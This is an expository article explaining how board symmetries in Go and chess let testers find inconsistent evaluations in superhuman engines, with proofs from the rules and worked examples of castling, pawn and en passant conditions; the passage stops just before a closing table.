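# Board symmetries as consistency checks for superhuman chess and Go engines

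## How a position can test an engine that plays better than its testers

A chess or Go engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. The best engines have outplayed every human for years. The project behind the free chess engine Stockfish writes that nobody can now rate it on a human scale, because a person would first have to score a handful of wins and draws against it. Yet people far weaker than an engine can still find some of its mistakes by using the symmetry of the board. A square board looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection. In some games the rules also stay the same, so a position and its turned or reflected copy are worth exactly the same. An engine that evaluates the two differently is wrong about at least one of them. This test works only where the rules guarantee that the two positions are equal. The rules of Go do so for all eight ways of turning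 or reflecting the board, while those of chess do so for fewer, and only under certain conditions.

### What an engine takes in and puts out

An engine starts from a state, which is everything needed to continue the game under the rules. A chess state includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, which castling moves each side has not yet forfeited (the castling rights), the square where a pawn may capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares (the en passant square), and enough of the game's history to apply the draw rules for repeated positions and for long stretches without progress. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) fed chess states to their engine AlphaZero as a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers, including the piece placements of the eight most recent positions.

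The engine returns a move and an evaluation. The evaluation is its estimate of the state's value, which is the result under perfect play by both sides. Engines use different scales. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, uses a scale from -1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Its *Alphazero Primer* gives the simplest formula as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a state with a 50% chance of a win, 40% of a draw and 10% of a loss scores 0.4. Stockfish reports centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit once roughly measured extra material, but the project now defines it so that an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) describes training the Go engine KataGo to predict the winner, the final owner of every point on the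 board and the final margin.

An engine's static evaluation is its estimate of a position before it looks at any further moves. Stockfish used to compute this as a weighted sum of features hand-written by human experts, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, the project deleted that code in August 2023, when it was about 250 rating points weaker than the engine's neural network. AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo have always used neural networks, and theirs also output a probability for each legal move.

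### Two kinds of search

A static evaluation scores a position as it stands, and it is least reliable when a capture or a check is pending. Engines therefore look ahead, which is called search, and the evaluation a user normally sees is the result of this search.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, a shortcut for an older method called minimax. In minimax, the engine follows each of its moves and each reply down to some depth, gives every final position a static evaluation, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. After A, Black can choose between positions worth +0.3 and -0.2 to White. Black chooses the second, so A is worth -0.2. If the first reply the engine examines after B leads to -0.5, then B is worth at most -0.5, which is worse than A whatever Black's other replies lead to. Alpha-beta search skips those other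 replies, and this never changes the minimax answer.

Stockfish also discards moves that merely look unpromising, which can change the answer. By the project's own figures, version 15.1 followed some lines well past its nominal depth, which counts single moves ahead, but in its deepest searches it considered on average only about 1.5 moves at each step, out of the 20 to 40 that a position usually offers. It can therefore overlook a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found. Scores also change with depth. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), a study of positions that Stockfish 18 rates as level, accepts a position only if Stockfish's evaluations at depths 20, 25 and 28 agree within 50 centipawns. It mixes odd and even depths because scores tend to swing between the two. Comparing the evaluations of two positions therefore requires using the same depth and other settings for both.

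AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search. Here the engine grows a tree of positions one visit at a time. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated, runs the network on it, and carries the result back up the path, where it updates a running average at every position on the way. At each fork it takes the move with the highest value of

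Q + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average evaluation of everything found so far beyond that move, P is the probability the network gave the move at the outset, N counts earlier visits to it, N(parent) counts visits to the position where the fork lies, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network likes and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks with each visit. After a set number of visits the engine plays the move it has visited most.

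Averaging reduces the effect of a single faulty static evaluation. If one position among a hundred below some move is off by 1.0, an average over the hundred shifts by 0.01. Minimax can carry the same error to the top of the search tree undiminished, because it selects extreme values and a badly wrong evaluation is often extreme. Silver and colleagues suggested this as a reason why averaging suits neural networks, whose errors are harder to foresee than those of a handwritten formula. The argument applies only to errors that point in different directions. If the network misjudges a whole family of related positions in the same way, the average will have the same error. Stockfish, which uses minimax, has the advantage in speed. In 2017 it examined 70 million chess positions a second to AlphaZero's 80 thousand, and the Stockfish project gives a figure of over 500 million for version 18 on the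 most powerful hardware.

### Testing without the right answer

Matches measure an engine's overall strength, but they don't show whether it was right to evaluate a particular middlegame position at 0.4. In software testing, a way to decide whether an output is correct is called a test oracle, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, describe this problem in chess, where the engine plays better than any potential tester, so the tester can't reliably tell whether its evaluation is wrong. A longer search improves the estimate but doesn't give an exact value. The exception is the endgame, where databases called tablebases give exact values for every position with up to about seven pieces.

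Testers who can't tell whether a program's output is correct can still check whether its outputs agree with each other. This kind of consistency check is called metamorphic testing. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, trace it to a 1998 technical report by T. Y. Chen and co-workers, and explain it with a program that computes sines. Few people know whether -0.5365 is the right output for sin(12), but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding explains, the program has a fault.

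Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a general form. Take inputs x₁ and x₂ with unknown true answers y₁ and y₂. The tester needs a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers such that

if P(x₁, x₂) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂) holds.

A consistency check relies on a rule that if two inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfy P, then their correct outputs y₁ and y₂ satisfy Q. A person must know that this rule is true and be able to verify both P and Q. The tester finds inputs that satisfy P, runs the engine f on both, and checks whether Q(f(x₁), f(x₂)) holds. If it doesn't, at least one output is wrong, because correct outputs would equal y₁ and y₂ and therefore satisfy Q.

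When a board symmetry applies, an engine should give a position and its rotated copy the same value. Other consistency checks also use a relation between inputs to determine how the outputs must be related. When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value, but Leela Chess Zero scores each position for the player to move, so the second evaluation must be the negative of the first. The required relation can also be an inequality. A forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues mostly used checks that hold without exception, which find fewer violations, but each violation is a real error. Both they and Méndez and colleagues found violations in superhuman chess engines.

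### How wrong the engine must be

A failed symmetry check also puts a floor under the size of the error. Let v be the value that the two states share, and let a and b be the engine's evaluations of them. The gap is |a − b|. Since a − b = (a − v) − (b − v),

|a − b| ≤ |a − v| + |b − v|.

The two terms on the right are the errors in the two evaluations. They add up to at least the gap between the evaluations, so at least one evaluation is wrong by at least half that gap.

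Suppose an engine evaluates a position at 0.7 and its rotated copy at 0.1, on a scale from -1 to 1. Both positions have the same true value, so at least one evaluation is off by 0.3 or more. The larger error is exactly 0.3 if the true value is 0.4, midway between the two evaluations, and greater otherwise. With all eight rotated and reflected versions of a position, the tester can halve the difference between the highest and lowest evaluations to find the minimum size of the largest error.

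In chess under perfect play, the larger error here must be more than half the gap, because every state is a win, a draw or a loss, so v can only be 1, 0 or -1. The errors are 0.7 and 0.1 if the position is a draw, 0.3 and 0.9 if it is a win, and 1.7 and 1.1 if it is a loss, so the larger is at least 0.7. But by that standard an engine that gives both states 0.4 is also wrong by at least 0.4, even though that value may only mean that White has good winning chances against a fallible opponent. Half the gap is the safer figure because it holds for any target that the two states share, including expected results between fallible players. The rules alone can guarantee a shared target for perfect play, but for fallible players one must also assume that they play equally well whichever way round the board is.

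Centipawn scores of 200 and 600 both indicate a probable win, while scores of 200 and -200, which are just as far apart, indicate a probable win and a probable loss. Fluri and colleagues therefore converted Stockfish's scores to a scale from -1 to 1.

The gap does not show which evaluation is less accurate. In the example, 0.1 is worse if the position is a win and 0.7 is worse if it is a draw, but the tester cannot evaluate the position and so cannot tell which case applies. A gap of zero is even weaker evidence. An engine that gives 0.7 to both a drawn position and its rotated copy passes the check, though it is wrong by 0.7 both times. A program that returned 0 for every position would pass every symmetry check. The check can detect only the part of the error that differs between the two versions, because any error they share cancels when the tester subtracts one evaluation from the other.

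### The transformations, and two meanings of "mirror"

The eight board symmetries are four rotations, including the zero-degree rotation, and four reflections. None of them changes the colours of the pieces or the side to move. Chess also has a colour swap, which reflects the board top to bottom, exchanges the colours of the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights, and moves the en passant square to match.

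The table applies all nine to a small position from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Vertical Flipping*. Black has only a king, on a8. White has a king on b6, a knight on a6 and a bishop on e6, and it is White's move. Files a to h are numbered 1 to 8, so each square can be written as a pair (f, r) of file and rank.

| Transformation | (f, r) goes to | Lone king | Other king | Knight | Bishop | To move |
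|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (f, r) | a8 | b6 | a6 | e6 | White |
| Quarter turn clockwise | (r, 9 − f) | h8 | f7 | f8 | f4 | White |
| Half-turn | (9 − f, 9 − r) | h1 | g3 | h3 | d3 | White |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (9 − r, f) | a1 | c2 | c1 | c5 | White |
| Left-right reflection | (9 − f, r) | h8 | g6 | h6 | d6 | White |
| Top-bottom reflection | (f, 9 − r) | a1 | b3 | a3 | e3 | White |
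| Reflection in the a1–h8 diagonal | (r, f) | h1 | f2 | f1 | f5 | White |
| Reflection in the a8–h1 diagonal | (9 − r, 9 − f) | a8 | c7 | c8 | c4 | White |
| Colour swap | (f, 9 − r), colours exchanged | a1 | b3 | a3 | e3 | Black |

In the original position, White mates in one move by playing the bishop to d5, and in every other row a matching bishop move also mates. The mate works in all nine versions because the position has no pawns and no castling rights. The top-bottom reflection and the colour swap put the pieces on the same squares and differ only in who owns them and who moves. After a colour swap, an evaluation for the player to move should stay the same, but an evaluation from White's side should change sign.

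The literature has no settled names for these operations. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizontal Mirroring* page, mirroring means the left-right reflection. In the Python library python-chess, mirror() performs the colour swap on a board but only the top-bottom reflection on a bare set of squares. Fluri and colleagues use "board mirroring" for plain reflections and "position mirroring" for the colour swap, which they check separately, with different results. The distinction matters because plain reflections, unlike the colour swap, generally don't work on ordinary positions with pawns and castling rights. A tester who reads "mirror" as left-right and applies it to a position where White can still castle may be comparing two positions with different values.

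## Why all eight symmetries hold in Go

A tester who can't evaluate a position can still prove from the rules alone that its rotated copy has the same value. Any game played from the original position can be copied move for move on the rotated board, with the same result. In Go this works for every rotation and reflection because the only feature of the board that matters to the rules is which points are adjacent.

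### What makes a transformation an exact symmetry

Schiffel (2010), in *Symmetry Detection in General Game Playing*, defines symmetries for programs that receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without further help. For two players who take turns, the definition comes to this. A symmetry σ matches every state s with a state σ(s) and every move m with a move σ(m), one-to-one, such that:

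- The same player is to move in s and in σ(s).
- A move m is legal in s exactly when σ(m) is legal in σ(s).
- If m leads from s to t, then σ(m) leads from σ(s) to σ(t).
- The game is over in s exactly when it is over in σ(s), and the results are then equal.

Schiffel's general definition also allows symmetries that exchange the players, provided that a win for one corresponds to a win for the other. Swapping the black and white stones would exchange the players, unlike rotating or reflecting the board.

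None of the conditions involves the opening position, so a symmetry applies to every state, including those reached from an asymmetric placement of handicap stones. Reversing a symmetry gives another symmetry, and so does applying one symmetry after another, as *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) notes for games in which all players choose simultaneously. Checking a quarter turn and one reflection is therefore enough to establish all eight board symmetries, because combinations of these two produce the rest.

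### Why the value stays the same

Let V(s) be the value of s from Black's side. If the game is over, V(s) is the result. Otherwise, as in minimax, it is the highest value among the states that the next turn can lead to if Black is to move, and the lowest if White is. The claim is that

V(σ(s)) = V(s) for every state s.

The proof works backwards from finished games. If the game is over in s, it is also over in σ(s) with the same result, so V(σ(s)) = V(s). Now suppose this equality holds for every state from which the game can last at most k more turns, and take a state s from which it can last k + 1. If it is Black's turn, each legal move m leads from s to some state t, and σ(m) leads from σ(s) to σ(t). From t the game can last at most k turns, so V(σ(t)) = V(t). Since σ matches the legal moves in s one-to-one with those in σ(s), Black chooses from the same values in both states, and the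 highest is the same. If it is White's turn, the same argument works with the lowest value. Starting from k = 0 and repeating this step covers every state.

It also follows that m is a best move in s exactly when σ(m) is a best move in σ(s). But comparing an engine's moves is a less reliable test than comparing its evaluations. If two moves in s are equally good, the engine can play one of them in s and the counterpart of the other in σ(s) without making a mistake.

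The induction requires a limit on how long a game can last. In Go, this limit comes from the superko rule, which forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. Each of the 361 points is black, white or empty, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ positions, and every stone played must produce a new one. At most one pass can come before each stone, because two in a row end the game. A game can therefore last at most 2 · 3³⁶¹ turns.

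Not all rule sets include superko. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) contrasts it with the Japanese rules, which forbid only an immediate recapture. Under those rules a position with three such captures can repeat forever, and the game then has no result. A copying argument covers these endless games, which the induction doesn't. Suppose a player has a strategy that secures some result from s. Starting from σ(s), the player can translate each of the opponent's moves back to the original board, find the strategy's reply there, and translate that reply forward. The two games match at every turn, so either they end together with the same result or neither ends.

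Both arguments show that two values are equal without calculating either. Calculating them can be extremely hard. Bläser and Czerner proved that when the board can be any size, deciding whether Black can win under superko is EXPSPACE-complete if the input is a position and a compact description of the earlier positions. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input.

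### Rules that depend only on adjacency

The shortest complete rules of Go are those of John Tromp and Bill Taylor, which computer programs often use. Tromp and Taylor (1995), in *The game of Go*, treat the game as one of colouring points. In outline:

1. Every point of the grid is black, white or empty. The grid starts empty, and the players take turns, Black first.
2. A point reaches a colour if a path of horizontally or vertically adjacent points leads from it to a point of that colour, and every point before the last has the same colour as the starting point.
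3. A turn is a pass or a move. To move, a player colours an empty point, then empties all the opponent's points that do not reach an empty point, and then does the same with the player's own points.
4. A move may not recreate an earlier colouring of the whole grid.
5. Two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores the points of their own colour plus the empty points that reach only that colour, and the higher score wins.

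The empty points next to a chain of connected stones are its liberties, so the third rule amounts to removing chains that have no liberties left.

Let g be any one-to-one map of the grid onto itself that keeps adjacent points adjacent and non-adjacent points non-adjacent. Applying g moves each stone from its point P to g(P), so P is free for a new stone on the old board exactly when g(P) is free on the new one. A path of adjacent points becomes another path of adjacent points with the same colours, so a stone reaches an empty point exactly when its counterpart does, and corresponding stones are captured. Since g is one-to-one, different positions have different images. A move therefore recreates an earlier position exactly when its counterpart does in the other game, provided g has been applied to all the earlier positions too. The scores are counts of points, which g doesn't change, and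 a pass involves no point. So g meets all four conditions for an exact symmetry.

Conversely, a map that changed which points are adjacent would change some captures, because a lone stone is captured exactly when the opponent has filled every point next to it.

Silver and colleagues also describe the rules of Go as translationally invariant, because a capture works the same way everywhere on the board. But sliding a whole position one column to the right is not a symmetry, since it pushes the last column off the edge.

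The result also holds under other Go rules. Tromp and Taylor let players remove their own stones by suicide, which many rule sets forbid, and KataGo supports several ko and scoring rules. All of these rules depend only on adjacency, whether two positions are equal, and counts of points, stones or turns.

### Why a square grid has exactly eight

On an n-by-n grid, the distance between two points is the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other, moving between adjacent points. A map that preserves adjacency also preserves these distances. It sends corners to corners, because only corners have two neighbours, so the bottom-left corner has four possible destinations. The bottom-right corner is n − 1 steps from the bottom-left, so it must go to one of the two corners n − 1 steps from that destination. The two corners therefore have at most 4 × 2 = 8 combinations of destinations.

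These choices determine where every other point goes. With columns x counted from the left and rows y from the bottom, the point (x, y) is x + y − 2 steps from the bottom-left corner and n − x + y − 1 steps from the bottom-right one. No other point has the same pair of distances. The image of (x, y) must be at these same distances from the images of the two corners, so it can only be in one place. There are therefore at most eight maps, and the four rotations and four reflections are all different, so they are the full set.

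The table lists the eight symmetries of the 19-by-19 board. It shows where each one moves a stone on (17, 16), a common opening move, and the stones in a capture in the bottom-left corner. In that capture, White has a stone on (1, 1), Black has one on (2, 1), and Black takes the white stone by playing on (1, 2).

| Transformation | (x, y) goes to | Opening stone | White's corner stone | Black's first stone | Black captures by playing |
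|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x, y) | (17, 16) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Quarter turn clockwise | (y, 20 − x) | (16, 3) | (1, 19) | (1, 18) | (2, 19) |
| Half-turn | (20 − x, 20 − y) | (3, 4) | (19, 19) | (18, 19) | (19, 18) |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (20 − y, x) | (4, 17) | (19, 1) | (19, 2) | (18, 1) |
| Left-right reflection | (20 − x, y) | (3, 16) | (19, 1) | (18, 1) | (19, 2) |
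| Top-bottom reflection | (x, 20 − y) | (17, 4) | (1, 19) | (2, 19) | (1, 18) |
| Reflection in the diagonal from bottom left | (y, x) | (16, 17) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Reflection in the diagonal from top left | (20 − y, 20 − x) | (4, 3) | (19, 19) | (19, 18) | (18, 19) |

The capture happens twice in each corner, once for each order in which Black can play the two stones. In every row, Black's last stone fills the white stone's only remaining liberty.

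Six of the eight transformations undo themselves, and the two quarter turns undo each other. When a program runs a network on a rotated board, the resulting moves refer to the rotated points, so the program has to turn them back. Google's *symmetries.py* (2018), a file from a Go program, therefore lists the inverse of each transformation. It leaves the probability of a pass unchanged because a pass has no location. For training, it produces the eight versions of the board from three yes-or-no choices: whether to flip left to right, flip top to bottom, and swap rows with columns.

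### Ko, komi and the shape of the board

Because Go bans repeated positions, the state of a game includes its history. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) state that a position and its image under a symmetry have the same value if that symmetry also maps one history to the other. Their program's exact results on small boards show how much history can matter. On an empty 4-by-7 board, Black wins by 12 points under superko. An earlier program found a 28-point win under rules with a simpler ban on recapture and special provisions for passes and cycles. In one line of play that explains the difference, a large White group survives because superko forbids Black from recapturing a single stone.

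If a tester rotated a ko position by 180 degrees but left out the earlier positions, the forbidden recapture would become legal. The two states could then have different values, so a gap between the engine's evaluations would not show that the engine was inconsistent. Including the earlier positions without rotating them would ban the wrong moves. Under a rule that forbids only immediate recapture, the state needs a much shorter record, but the forbidden point still has to rotate with the board.

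Black has an advantage from moving first, so players usually agree to add a fixed number of points, the komi, to White's score. These points belong to a player and not to a place on the board, so rotations and reflections don't affect them. Exchanging the colours of all the stones, however, is not a symmetry unless the komi also goes to the other player or there is none. Suppose Black finishes with 183 points and White with 178, and the komi is 5.5. White wins by half a point. If the colours are exchanged but White keeps the komi, White has 183 points to Black's 178 and wins by 10.5 with the komi. If the exchange were a symmetry, Black would have won by half a point.

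When the colours are exchanged, the turn must also pass to the other player. Kharma and Schintke's program proved that Black, moving first on an empty 5-by-5 board, can win all 25 points. Exchanging the colours of the stones leaves an empty board unchanged, so Black still wins all 25 points unless White is given the first move. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes a common way to enlarge Go training sets by exchanging the colours and inverting the results. If komi stays with White, some of the inverted results will be wrong, mostly in close games.

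On a rectangular board with sides of different lengths and at least two rows, only four of the eight transformations remain: no change, the half-turn, and the left-right and top-bottom reflections. The bottom-left corner can still go to any of the four corners, but its destination now determines where the bottom-right corner goes, because the neighbouring corners are no longer equally far away. MathWorld's *Graph Automorphism* gives the same count for a 2-by-3 grid. Kharma and Schintke used these symmetries to reduce the 30 possible first stones on a 5-by-6 board to nine, making ten separate problems with a pass included. A quarter turn produces a 6-by-5 board. Corresponding positions on the two boards have the same value, so a tester could still compare them if the engine accepts both shapes.

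The symmetries depend on the number of lines, not the spacing between them. Wooden boards are usually not exactly square, as a player points out in *First move etiquette*, a discussion on the Online-Go forum. This doesn't change which points are adjacent.

### Why human games favour one corner

Professional players don't use the four corners equally. *Go move frequencies*, a count of the moves in 49,000 professional games, shows that they play the upper-right 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges, more often than the other three 4-4 points. They play the lower-right one much less often, because in that corner they prefer points on the third line from one edge and the fourth from the other.

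Etiquette explains at least part of this. The British Go Association's *Etiquette, Attitudes & Advice* describes a first move in the upper right corner as customary. KGS's *Game Playing Etiquette*, the guide of another Go server, narrows this to the lower-right half of that corner and adds that online dictionaries of corner sequences follow the same convention. According to the opening post of *First move etiquette*, the custom is a courtesy to the opponent, since most people are right-handed and can reach some parts of the board more easily than others.

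Counting equivalent moves together removes the effect of the custom. *A little database night music* (2012), a forum post about a database of some 72,000 games, does this for opening moves nearer the centre than the fourth line. There are 121 such points, but only 21 are distinct under rotation and reflection. In the database, 141 games opened at the centre point, and 48 opened at one of the four points on the fifth line from two adjacent edges.

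Players may also be better at reading positions in the orientation they know. A contributor to the Online-Go discussion imagines a server that randomly turns or flips the board after the first move, and suggests that unfamiliar orientations could affect how well people play. If so, two equivalent positions could have different winning rates among humans even though their values under perfect play are the same. A network trained to predict the results of human games could then learn a real difference between orientations. Even if there were no such difference, its training data would contain far more examples of some orientations than of others.

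### Symmetric positions and symmetric networks

The rules are symmetric in every position, but a position is itself symmetric only if a rotation or reflection leaves it unchanged. The empty board has all eight symmetries, so its 361 points give only 55 distinct opening moves. After a black stone on (16, 16), only one reflection preserves the position, and White has 189 distinct replies on the board. After a black stone on (17, 16) instead, no symmetry remains, and all 360 replies on the board may have different values.

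Consistency checks are more useful on asymmetric positions than on symmetric ones. If a rotation leaves the whole state unchanged, as on the empty board, the engine receives the same input twice. Any engine without random variation will then return the same evaluation, so the check can't reveal an inconsistency.

Under superko, a symmetric arrangement of stones also doesn't guarantee that mirrored moves are equally good. Suppose Black plays (17, 16), White plays the centre, and Black plays (16, 17). The board is now symmetric about a diagonal, but its history is not. Superko forbids the players from recreating the position with a single black stone on (17, 16), but still allows the position with a single black stone on (16, 17), because it has never occurred. This is very unlikely to matter so early in a game, but a proof has to cover this case. Kharma and Schintke's program treats two mirrored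 moves as one only if the symmetry also leaves every earlier position unchanged.

A network respects a symmetry σ if its output f satisfies f(σ(s)) = f(s) for every state s. The proof that V(σ(s)) = V(s) doesn't guarantee that a network does this. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), a paper on programs that learn by trial and error, starts from the fact that symmetric choices have equal value under optimal play and builds networks whose structure enforces the symmetry. An ordinary network has no such constraint. Training it on all eight versions of each position, as AlphaGo Zero did, pushes its eight evaluations closer together but doesn't force them to be equal.

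## Which symmetries survive the rules of chess

The rules of Go are the same in every direction on the board, but those of chess are not, because pawns move only forward and castling starts from fixed squares. Fluri and colleagues give these as the only two reasons why the orientation of a chessboard matters. Castling rights break every rotation and reflection that keeps the colours of the pieces, and pawns break all of these except the left-right reflection. The colour swap is exact in every position, including those with pawns and castling rights.

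### What a chess state contains

Chess programs usually write a position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a test of how consistently language models evaluate chess positions, list its six fields:

1. The pieces, rank by rank from the eighth to the first, with capital letters for White, small letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares.
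2. The side to move.
3. The castling rights: K and Q for White's kingside and queenside castling, k and q for Black's.
4. The en passant square.
5. The number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move.
6. The number of the current full move.

The last FEN field has no effect on play, but the fifth, which counts half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, does. Under the laws of the international chess federation, FIDE (2022), a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, or when the same position occurs for the third time. After 75 such moves by each side, or on the fifth occurrence, the game is drawn without a claim. FEN has no field for earlier positions, so a tester has to record them separately.

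The draw rules work the same way in every orientation. A transformed state keeps its move count, and the tester transforms the earlier positions along with the current one, as in Go under superko. Claiming a draw is a player's choice, so it carries over to the transformed game just as a move does. The automatic draws limit the length of a game, so the induction that worked for Go also works for chess.

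Some of the symmetries below hold only for states without castling rights, and some of these also require that there be no pawns. The induction still works for them, because a player can't regain a lost castling right and no move adds a pawn, so every state that follows one meeting the condition also meets it. Earlier positions with castling rights or pawns that have since gone can't occur again, so they can't count towards a repetition.

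### The colour swap

If you reflect a chess position top to bottom and swap the colours, every legal move in the original has exactly one counterpart in the result. White's pawns start on the second rank and move up to promote on the eighth, while Black's start on the seventh and move down to promote on the first, so the reflection and colour swap turn one pattern into the other. The reflection also takes White's king square, e1, to Black's, e8, and White's rook squares to Black's, so White's right to castle kingside becomes Black's. The other pieces move the same way for both colours.

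A win for White becomes a win for Black, so if V is measured from White's side,

V(σ(s)) = −V(s).

This is the kind of symmetry that exchanges the players, which Schiffel's general definition allows.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* gives an example from the Giuoco Piano opening. White has a pawn on e4, a bishop on c4 and a knight on f3. Black has a pawn on e5, a bishop on c5 and a knight on c6, and it is White's move. After the colour swap, the pawns and bishops are on the same squares and all four castling rights remain, but White's knight is on c3, Black's is on f6, and it is Black's move.

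The colour swap can produce a state that no game reaches. Applied to the starting position, it gives the same arrangement with Black to move. With all pawns at home and all castling rights intact, only knights can have moved, and each side needs an even number of knight moves to restore the arrangement, so it must be White's turn. The two states still have opposite values from White's side, because the proof depends only on the moves that can follow.

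Kryukov (2014), in *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames*, points out that a colour swap applies to any position and never produces the same one, because it changes whose turn it is. A tester therefore always has a second position to compare, unlike with the empty Go board.

### The left-right reflection

The pawn rules survive left-right reflection. A pawn advances along its own file and captures on the adjacent files, and the reflection keeps every square on its rank. The reflection also moves pieces between light and dark squares, since a1 is dark and h1 is light. But the laws use square colours only to orient the board and to describe diagonals, so a bishop moves the same way on either colour.

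Castling is the only obstacle to left-right symmetry. In queenside castling, White's king moves from e1 to c1 and the rook from a1 to d1. In the reflected position, the king would have to move from d1 to f1 and the rook from h1 to e1. This move is illegal because a king can castle only from its original square, e1 or e8. The board has an even number of files, so there is no middle file for the king to start on. Kryukov therefore makes an exception for boards of odd width, where a king on the middle file would stay there when reflected. Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, allows castling from d1, but the king still ends up on c1 or g1, not f1.

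Programs that reflect a position usually delete its castling rights. In the forum thread *Position flipping*, the chess programmer sje points out that the reflection then has no inverse. Suppose two states are identical except that White can still castle in one of them. Both reflect to the same state, so the reflection does not pair states one-to-one, which a symmetry must do. If the two original states have different values, the reflected state can match only one of them.

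A castling right matters even when castling is currently illegal. FIDE distinguishes between losing the right, which happens when the king or rook moves, and being temporarily prevented from castling, such as by a bishop standing between them or an enemy piece attacking a square the king must cross. The obstacle may disappear a few moves later, so a tester must check the castling field and not just the list of legal moves.

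The condition that no castling rights remain excludes many positions from the early part of a game. Hu and colleagues generated positions by playing up to 80 random single moves from the starting position. Of their 500 reflected pairs, 349 came from originals with castling rights. They deleted the rights in the reflected copy and kept a pair only if Stockfish's evaluations of the two versions, at depth 10, differed by at most 80 centipawns and its estimated winning chances by at most 0.05. These 349 pairs are therefore only approximately equivalent, by Stockfish's evaluations, while the rules guarantee that the other 151 are equivalent.

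Once both sides have lost their castling rights, the reflection is exact for the rest of the game, however many pawns remain. Fluri and colleagues used reflections only on positions without pawns, which is a stricter condition than this reflection requires.

### En passant

A pawn that advances two squares can pass an enemy pawn that could have captured it had it advanced only one. The en passant rule lets the enemy pawn capture it anyway, but only on the next move. Both the left-right reflection and the colour swap preserve this rule, as long as the tester moves the en passant square along with the pieces.

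Suppose White has a king on a8 and a pawn on e5. Black has a king on f8 and a pawn that has just advanced from d7 to d5. The en passant square is d6, and it is White's move:

K4k2/8/8/3pP3/8/8/8/8 w - d6 0 1

White can draw by capturing en passant. Black's king then wins the white pawn that landed on d6, leaving two bare kings. If White does anything else, Black's pawn queens on d1, because White's king is too far away to stop it, while Black's king is close enough to stop White's pawn. The en passant right is therefore worth half a point to White.

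| Version | White | Black | En passant square | To move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | King a8, pawn e5 | King f8, pawn d5 | d6 | White |
| Left-right reflection | King h8, pawn d5 | King c8, pawn e5 | e6 | White |
| Colour swap | King f1, pawn d4 | King a1, pawn e4 | d3 | Black |

All three are draws. If a test program reflects the pieces but drops the en passant square, the reflected position is lost for White. An engine that evaluated both positions perfectly would then fail the check, and the tester would blame the engine for a mistake in the test. Leaving the square on d6 is also wrong, because the pawn that has just advanced is now on the e-file.

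Some programs record an en passant square after every two-square pawn advance, even if no enemy pawn can use it. Kryukov notes that two positions that differ only in an unusable en passant square have the same legal moves. Their values are therefore equal, although the engine receives different text for each. The python-chess library (Fiekas, *Source code for chess*) provides three conventions for writing the square ("legal", "fen" and "xfen"). A tester should use the same one for both versions of a position.

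### Pawn direction and the remaining transformations

The other reflections and the rotations change the direction in which pawns would have to move. Suppose White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a7, Black has only a king on d4, and it is White's move. White promotes the pawn to a queen at once and wins. A top-bottom reflection puts White's king on h8, the pawn on a2 and Black's king on d5. White's pawn still has to reach the eighth rank, which now takes at least five moves. Black's king catches it, and the game is a draw. A half-turn gives the left-right mirror image of this second position, with the pawn on h2, and is also a draw.

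Quarter turns and diagonal reflections would require pawns to move sideways. They can also put pawns on squares they can never occupy. A clockwise quarter turn takes a white pawn from a7 to g8, on the last rank, where it would have to promote. Reflection in the a1–h8 diagonal takes it to g1, behind the rank where White's pawns start.

All of these transformations become exact when the board has no pawns and neither side has castling rights. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the ordinary moves of the other pieces. Removing the pawns doesn't remove castling rights, so a tester has to check both conditions. For their half-turn test, Hu and colleagues took positions reached by random moves and deleted all the pawns. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position still had castling rights.

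A half-turn that also exchanges the colours and the side to move is equivalent to a colour swap followed by a left-right reflection. It's easy to confuse with the colour swap alone because it shows the board as the opponent sees it from across the table. Pawns still move in the correct direction, since White's pawns moving up become Black's pawns moving down. But the transformation takes White's king from e1 to d8, one file away from where Black's king can castle. Like the reflection, it therefore requires that neither side has castling rights.

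The colour swap and the half-turn are easy to confuse in code. Programs often number the squares from 0 to 63, starting at a1 and going along each rank in turn. In binary, each number has three digits for the rank and three for the file. The colour swap inverts only the rank digits, which takes e1 (4) to e8 (60), while the half-turn inverts all six, which takes e1 to d8 (59). According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Peter Jennings's program *MicroChess* (1976) used the half-turn to switch between the two players' views of the board, and needed special handling for castling and en passant.

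The table gives the condition for each transformation, with the two features that cause the trouble.

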